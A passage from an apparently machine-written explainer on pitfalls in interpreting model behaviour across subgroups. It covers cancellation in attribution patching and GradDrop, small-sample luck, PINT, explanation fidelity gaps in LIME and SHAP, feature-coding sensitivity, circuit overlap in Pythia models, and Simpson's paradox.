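| Layer | Model complied | Model failed | Pooled, equal numbers | Pooled, three to one |
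|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | +0.02 to +0.07 | −0.15 | −0.07 to −0.04 | −0.02 to +0.02 |
| 27 | +0.38 | −0.14 to −0.11 | +0.12 to +0.14 | +0.25 to +0.26 |

In an average over three successes for every failure, layer 24 would appear to have no effect. Layer 27 would appear to suppress the forbidden word in general, even though it promotes the word on some prompts.

These opposite signs need careful interpretation because Rana grouped the prompts by outcome. Where the model failed, the forbidden word was already likely, so its probability had more room to fall than to rise. Where the model complied, the word was unlikely, so its probability had more room to rise. Rana acknowledges that the definition of failure accounts for part of the difference between the groups.

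The choice of prompts also affects the average. Layer 27 is the last layer, so replacing its output gives the prediction the model makes without the instruction. The change is therefore the instruction's total effect with the sign reversed, and Rana measured that effect on all 2,500 prompts. Even in the failures, the instruction lowered the word's probability by 0.19 on average when the word was very likely to begin with, but raised it by 0.41 when the word was unlikely. The 250 prompts came equally from five levels of initial probability, but 438 of the 624 failures belong to the highest level. Across all the failures, the average change at layer 27 would probably be slightly positive, so the figure in the table is negative because of how Rana balanced the sample.

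The instruction made the forbidden word less likely on average, but it made the word more likely in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes, or about one prompt in six overall.

Rana also found that the model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes. This pattern cannot explain why the model failed, although the explanation would have seemed convincing from the failures alone.

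The same problem can arise with steering, where researchers add a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Raising x1 for everyone in the worked model is a simple example, since it appears to work on average but has the opposite effect in B. Reporting the share of prompts for which the output moves the wrong way, 10% in the worked model, would reveal the problem without group labels.

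### Cancellation within a single prompt

Effects can also cancel before anyone averages over prompts. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) studied attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate every component's individual patching effect at once. Patching each one in turn would be far too slow for a large model, because a single prompt of about 1,000 words or word pieces can involve billions of neuron activations. Researchers can instead use the estimates to choose which components to patch, but they may then never check a component whose estimate is wrongly close to zero.

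To stop effects on different prompts from cancelling, they take the absolute value of each prompt's estimate before averaging. They measure how much cancellation there would otherwise be with

cancellation ratio = 1 − |sum of effects| / sum of |effects|

which is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. They found frequent cancellation across 120 variations of a sentence like the one about Mary and John, but did not test how often it would cause someone to overlook an important component.

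A small group can have a reversed effect even when the ratio is low. In the worked model, the ratio for the per-unit effect of x1 is only 0.11, but the effect has the opposite sign in B.

Taking absolute values for each prompt does not help when the cancellation happens within one prompt. A component can affect the output both directly and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. Suppose its direct effect is +10 and its indirect effect is −9, for a true total of 1. If the gradient method overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, it gets −9.9 and a total of 0.1, which makes the component look a tenth as important as it is.

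Kramár and colleagues address this with a method called GradDrop. It repeats the estimate once for every layer, each time ignoring all effects that pass through that layer. It then adds up the absolute values of these estimates and divides the sum by the number of layers minus one.

Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. When GradDrop ignores that layer, only the direct effect of 10 remains. When it ignores the component's own layer, nothing remains. Each of the other ten estimates is still 0.1, so the result is

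(10 + 0 + 10 × 0.1) / 11 = 1

The exact match with the true total is a coincidence of these numbers. GradDrop is useful as long as it scores the component high enough for someone to check it. It adds one backward pass through the model for every layer.

In a test on Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranking of the three most important neurons that the basic method had missed. For two of them, the direct effect was about 5 and 12 times the size of the total effect, which is consistent with direct and indirect effects nearly cancelling. The third had no direct effect, so its error must have had another cause, perhaps cancellation between indirect paths.

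GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because this kind of cancellation depends on the exact prompt. A component that the method misses on one prompt will often have a clear effect on another, and averaging absolute values keeps that effect in the total.

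## When is a difference between subgroups real?

Dividing the data into subgroups can reveal differences that an average hides, but it can also produce misleading ones. A gap between two groups may be due to chance, or the explanation method may fit one group less well than the other. Two circuits may share few connections and still perform the same function. A gap can also be real but irrelevant to the analyst's question, because the analyst divided people by the wrong variable.

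### Luck in small groups

In the worked model, if the analyst holds each person's group at its true value, half of the people in B have an attribution of +0.5 for x1 and the other half −0.5. The true group mean is zero and the standard deviation is 0.5. The mean of a random sample will miss the true mean by a typical amount called the standard error:

standard error = standard deviation / √(number of examples)

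With 25 people, the standard error is 0.5 / 5 = 0.1. For one group chosen in advance, a sample mean more than 0.2 from zero would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

But analysts rarely look at only one mean. With twenty groups and ten features, there are 200. If all the true means are zero and each standard error is 0.1, about nine of the sample means will be more than 0.2 from zero, and the most extreme will typically be about 0.3 away. An analyst who reports only the most extreme group will therefore seem to have found an effect even when all the true means are zero.

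The simplest correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 200 comparisons, a mean must be at least about 0.37 from zero to count as significant. This prevents most false alarms, but it misses a true mean of 0.3 about three times in four.

A held-out check is often better. The analyst chooses the group using one part of the data and measures its mean on the rest. If luck produced the 0.3, the new mean will probably be close to zero. The analyst now makes only one comparison, so the ordinary threshold of 0.2 applies again. Even a real difference will usually shrink, because the analyst chose the group partly on the basis of luck in the first sample. Chang and colleagues reported their disparities on held-out data for this reason. The check is weak if few group members remain. With six people, as in their smallest student group, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives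 a standard error of 0.2.

The choice of statistic matters too. Raising x1 by one unit lowers the output by 0.5 for everyone in B, so one person would be enough to measure this effect. The signed attributions in B vary only because people have different values of x1. Effects vary more in real models, but measuring them directly still removes the noise that comes from differences in feature values.

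### Shuffling the outcome

A held-out check can confirm that a model behaves differently on new members of a group. It can't show whether the model learned this from a real pattern or from noise in its training data. A search for regions may split on either. Herbinger and colleagues designed a procedure called PINT to run before GADGET's search:

1. Shuffle the outcomes among the people but leave their features unchanged.
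2. Fit the same kind of model to the shuffled data.
3. Measure the spread of the individual effects for every feature.
4. Repeat these steps, for example 100 times.
5. Keep a feature for the search only if its spread in the original model is larger than about 95% of the shuffled values.

Shuffling breaks every real link between the features and the outcome, so any spread in the new models comes from noise or from correlations between features. Shuffling has to preserve these correlations because they can cause false interactions. If one feature is nearly a copy of another, a model can easily use one in place of the other.

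The researchers tested this with four features. The first two interacted, the third was nearly a copy of the second, and the fourth had no effect. Without PINT, GADGET split on the third feature in every setting and sometimes on the fourth. With PINT, it split only on the two that interacted. With 300 cases and partial dependence, PINT reduced the median number of regions from four to three, and these regions removed almost as much of the spread as those found without it.

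To measure false alarms, they ran another simulation 1,000 times with 500 cases and four independent features. When no feature affected the outcome, PINT flagged each one about 5% of the time, as intended. As they strengthened an interaction between two features, PINT flagged those two more often, until it did so almost every time. False alarms for the other two fell towards zero, because a model with a strong pattern to learn makes little use of irrelevant features, while a model trained on shuffled outcomes has only noise to learn from.

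Herbinger and colleagues call PINT a detection procedure instead of a formal test because the 5% rate is not guaranteed. They prove that

false-alarm rate ≤ 5% + ε

where ε measures how much more often the model finds a large false interaction in the real data than in shuffled data. Usually this should be zero, but it can be positive if features are strongly dependent and the false interaction is easier to learn than the true one.

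The 5% also applies to each feature separately. In an example with a spam filter, the researchers set aside 27 of 57 features because their effects hardly varied, tested the other 30 and kept 12. If none of the 30 interacted, we would expect one or two to pass by luck, so luck is unlikely to explain most of the 12.

PINT is more likely to miss small groups than large ones. If B made up 1% of the population instead of 10%, the spread for x1 in the worked model would fall from 0.2025 to 0.022 per person, while the noise in the shuffled models would stay about the same. A feature that fails the test may therefore still matter a great deal to a few people. PINT also ruled out the useful temperature split in the bike data.

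### Explanations that fit some groups worse

Some explanations, including LIME's, are simple models that imitate the model being explained, either near a single example or across the whole dataset. Their fidelity is how closely their predictions match that model's. If fidelity is lower in one group, a difference in attributions between groups may come from the imitation rather than the model itself.

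The worked model is an extreme case. A linear imitation of it that doesn't use the group input would be 0.85·x1 + 0.4·x2 + 0.2·x3. Its mean squared error is 0.06 in A and 5.06 in B, so it describes A well and B very badly.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured this problem on four public datasets. They trained a neural network and a logistic regression on half of each dataset, then fitted explanations using another part and tested them on a held-out tenth. They used LIME and SHAP to explain single predictions, and a short decision tree and a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature, as simple models of the predictions across a whole dataset. For the neural network, the table shows how many percentage points fidelity in the worst-explained group fell below the overall average.

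| Prediction | Groups | LIME | GAM | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 2, by sex | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam | 5, by race | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care | 2, by sex | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | 2, by race | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The gaps are large for the bar exam and mostly small elsewhere. The bar exam figures come from the worst of five groups, so chance may have inflated them if some of the groups were small. For the logistic regression, no shortfall was larger than 3.7 points. A simple explanation can approximate a simple model more easily than a complex one.

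Comparing a group with the average can also understate the difference between groups. In the income data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women, three times the gap from the average shown in the table. That ratio means the better-explained group made up about a third of the people. Women are about a third of this dataset, so LIME explained men worse. Balagopalan and colleagues note that the worst-explained group is not always the minority.

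For SHAP, the gaps were zero when the explanation used every feature, because SHAP's contributions add up to the model's output by design. Zero gaps therefore don't show that each contribution is correct. The SHAP explanation for the member of B whose x1 received +0.175 had perfect fidelity but the wrong sign for x1. When the researchers restricted SHAP to fewer features, which makes explanations easier to read, gaps appeared.

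Training the explanations differently helped only partly. Giving extra weight to cases that a first imitation got wrong reduced LIME's fidelity gaps between groups for the neural network on three of the four datasets. Training the decision trees on equal numbers from each group mostly didn't help. It is safer to calculate fidelity separately for each group before comparing attributions. If fidelity is low in one group, the analyst can change the feature in the original model's input and measure how the output changes.

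Related studies have found similar gaps using different measures. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, tested six explanation methods on three datasets and found that gaps were more likely for complex, highly non-linear models. Unlike Balagopalan and colleagues, they found that SHAP was among the methods more prone to gaps. The two results are compatible because an explanation's attributions can add up to the right output and still be wrong for individual features. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes further cases, including SHAP and LIME explanations that were less faithful and less stable for minority patients, and heatmaps from an image classifier that were less focused for men. The causes are less clear. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) notes that earlier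 studies focused on the outputs of explanation methods rather than on why the gaps arise.

### The same model with differently coded features

Attributions can also change when the analyst records a feature differently. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept the model fixed and changed only how they represented age and race in the data used for the explanation. For one person in a census dataset, age was the most important feature when recorded in years, but fell to fifth when they sorted ages into 12 bands of equal width and used the median age in each band. In some cases, age moved by as many as 20 places. When they merged White and Black people, or White and Asian people, into one category, the importance of race could fall almost to zero.

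SHAP compares a person with the background sample, and coarse categories make people look more alike. A 30-year-old applicant may stand out in a sample where most people are older, but if the data record only whether someone is under 50, the applicant may look typical. Revealing their age then changes the expected output less. Hwang and colleagues warn that a company could use coarse categories to hide a model's reliance on a protected trait without changing the model.

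Changing how a feature is coded can change attributions more for one subgroup than for another. For example, if age is coded in bands, and the bands are wide at the ages where one group is concentrated, most of that group's members will share a single value. An analyst can repeat the comparison with two or three reasonable codings and be suspicious of a gap that appears in only one.

### Circuits that look different but do the same job

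Researchers often compare circuits to judge whether a language model uses different mechanisms on two groups of prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different connections mean different mechanisms. In its copying task, a model sees five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and has to predict the target. All the words in a prompt were about equally common in the model's training data.

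The researchers used four frequency bands, from rarer to very common words, and a control that drew words from all the bands according to their frequency. They found three circuits for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), for a total of 75 circuits. Their method, ACDC, tests connections one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the output.

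The circuits seemed to specialise by word frequency. Circuits for rarer words were larger in all but the smallest model. In the largest model, they scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits for common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Two circuits from the same frequency band also shared slightly more connections than two from different bands, and chance did not explain the difference.

But the method gave quite different circuits even for the same band. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined connections, while two from different bands shared 36.6%. Of the connections that appeared in only one condition, 1% to 2% were in all three of that condition's circuits.

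To test whether these connections did anything special, the researchers started with a core of connections found in all five conditions. They added the connections found only in one band and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the band's own prompts

Transfer efficiency is near 1 when the connections help the other bands about as much as their own, and near 0 when they help only their own. In the largest model, the connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and 73.3 points on the others, which gives a transfer efficiency of 0.97. Across the five models, it ranged from 0.81 to 0.97. Connections labelled as specific to rare words were therefore almost as useful for common ones.

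A core of connections found in at least three of the five conditions kept at least 99% of the full circuit's accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters, but a core of those found in all five kept only 14% in the largest model. This suggests that the model has several interchangeable routes for the same computation and that ACDC keeps different ones each time, so requiring a connection to appear in every circuit would remove too much.

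### Checking that the test can find a real difference

A test that never finds specialisation would give the same result, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small models on a task with two known rules. The first symbol of the prompt determined whether a model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads damaged copying but not recall, and disabling the feed-forward blocks did the reverse. The researchers then ran their usual analysis on those six.

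| | Word frequency, largest Pythia model | Two known rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap within a condition | 0.385 | 0.789 |
| Overlap between conditions | 0.366 | 0.211 |
| Transfer efficiency | 0.97 | −0.06 |

The analysis clearly separated the two rules, so it can detect different mechanisms at least when they are this distinct. A pretrained model's mechanisms may overlap more, and the researchers acknowledge that the control doesn't cover such cases.

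A loose test can also make an incomplete circuit seem to work on every group. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search did not select. In the largest Pythia model, keeping these extra connections raised the strict core's accuracy by 85 percentage points.

The researchers repeated the main tests on a grammar task, where the model had to choose "is" or "are", and again found broad transfer. But circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger on this task. They note that they tested only one family of models, two tasks, one kind of variation and three circuits per condition. Their main test would also often miss an own-band advantage smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

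A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points appeared in all five models on the copying task. It disappeared when the researchers disabled connections by setting activations to zero, which they take as a sign that their usual way of disabling connections had caused it. For the larger models this evidence is weak, because zeroing activations reduced their accuracy almost to zero. When the researchers used average activations instead, the advantage was not statistically significant, but transfer efficiency in the largest model was only 0.66. A small specialised part therefore remains possible.

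The study is consistent with the evidence that models handle some prompt types differently. In tests by Rai and colleagues, some circuits failed on another variant's prompts, which is much stronger evidence of a difference than low overlap between circuits. Many of their variants changed the structure of the prompt, such as which box the question was about, and this may change the steps needed to answer. Copying a rare word, by contrast, takes the same steps as copying a common one. Vocabulary can still matter, as the failures with "Person X" labels showed.

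Good transfer between two groups doesn't prove that they share a mechanism in every detail. Franco and colleagues found that one attention head in GPT-2 Small receives different signals depending on the order of the names. A test that only keeps or removes whole connections could miss this difference.

### Why finer groups are not always better

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found a false pattern that disappeared when they divided the data by model. Across all their circuits, the correlation between a circuit's size and its share of connections common to every condition was 0.96, but the average correlation within a model was 0.01. The five models differed in both measures, so pooling them made the two seem related.

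In other cases, the pooled comparison is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses birth control pills, which can promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood but also prevent pregnancy, itself a cause of clots. Suppose that the yearly risks per 10,000 women are as follows:

| | Share who become pregnant | Risk if pregnant | Risk if not pregnant | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
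| Without the pill | 50% | 20 | 2 | 11 |
| With the pill | 5% | 24 | 6 | 6.9 |

The pill raises the risk by 4 in both groups but lowers it overall. If nothing else differs between the women, the overall figures are the right ones for someone deciding whether to take the pill, because preventing pregnancy is part of what the pill does. The comparison within groups measures only the pill's other effects.

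Pregnancy is a mediator here, meaning that the cause affects the outcome partly through it, whereas a confounder influences both the cause and the outcome. In the encyclopedia's main example, half of treated patients and half of untreated patients recover. But treated patients have a higher recovery rate than untreated patients among both men (about 61% against 57%) and women (44% against 40%). Women recover less often and make up a larger share of the treated group than of the untreated group, which hides the benefit. Weighting the rates for men and women by their shares of all 52 patients gives overall recovery rates of 51% with treatment and 47% without. The difference between these rates estimates the treatment's effect if sex is the only confounder.

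The data alone can't show whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator, since both causal structures can produce the same numbers. At Berkeley, department is a mediator if an applicant's sex influences where they apply. Comparing applicants within departments then shows how departments treated them, while the totals also reflect whatever led men and women to apply to different departments.

Dividing people by a shared effect of two causes can create a relationship between those causes. Suppose half of a lender's applicants have a job, half have savings, and the two are unrelated. The lender approves anyone with at least one of them. Among approved applicants, everyone without savings has a job, but only half of those with savings do, so jobs and savings look negatively related in this group.

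### Separating confounding from different effects

*De-paradox Tree* presents an algorithm that tries to separate confounding from effects that really differ between subgroups. Its main example is a job-training programme whose participants earned less than non-participants overall, but more within both the Black and non-Black groups. Black people had lower incomes on average and were more likely to join, so ethnicity distorted the overall comparison.

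The algorithm first divides people into groups in which participants and non-participants have similar characteristics. It then searches each group for subgroups with opposite effects, for example if the programme helped older people but not younger ones. A difference that disappears after this balancing was probably caused by confounding, while one that remains may be real. On a dataset with two planted subgroups, the algorithm found both, while a competing method found neither.

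These conclusions depend on assumptions that an algorithm can't check by searching for the most striking division. The analyst must have measured every important confounder and left out any variable that both the programme and earnings affect.

A model is easier to describe than the world because an analyst can change one input, hold the others fixed and run the model again, with no confounder to distort the result. Changing x1 in the worked model doesn't move anyone between A and B, so the two group effects and their average all describe the model correctly.

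This advantage disappears when an analyst treats the model's behaviour as evidence about the world. A model trained on the job-training data without ethnicity could predict lower earnings for participants. Its effect curve would describe the model correctly but would be a poor reason to close the programme.

An effect curve also leaves out changes that would follow in real life. In the lender's model from the first section, an applicant with neither a job nor savings gains 20 points from a job alone. If the job also let them save, their score would rise by 50 points.
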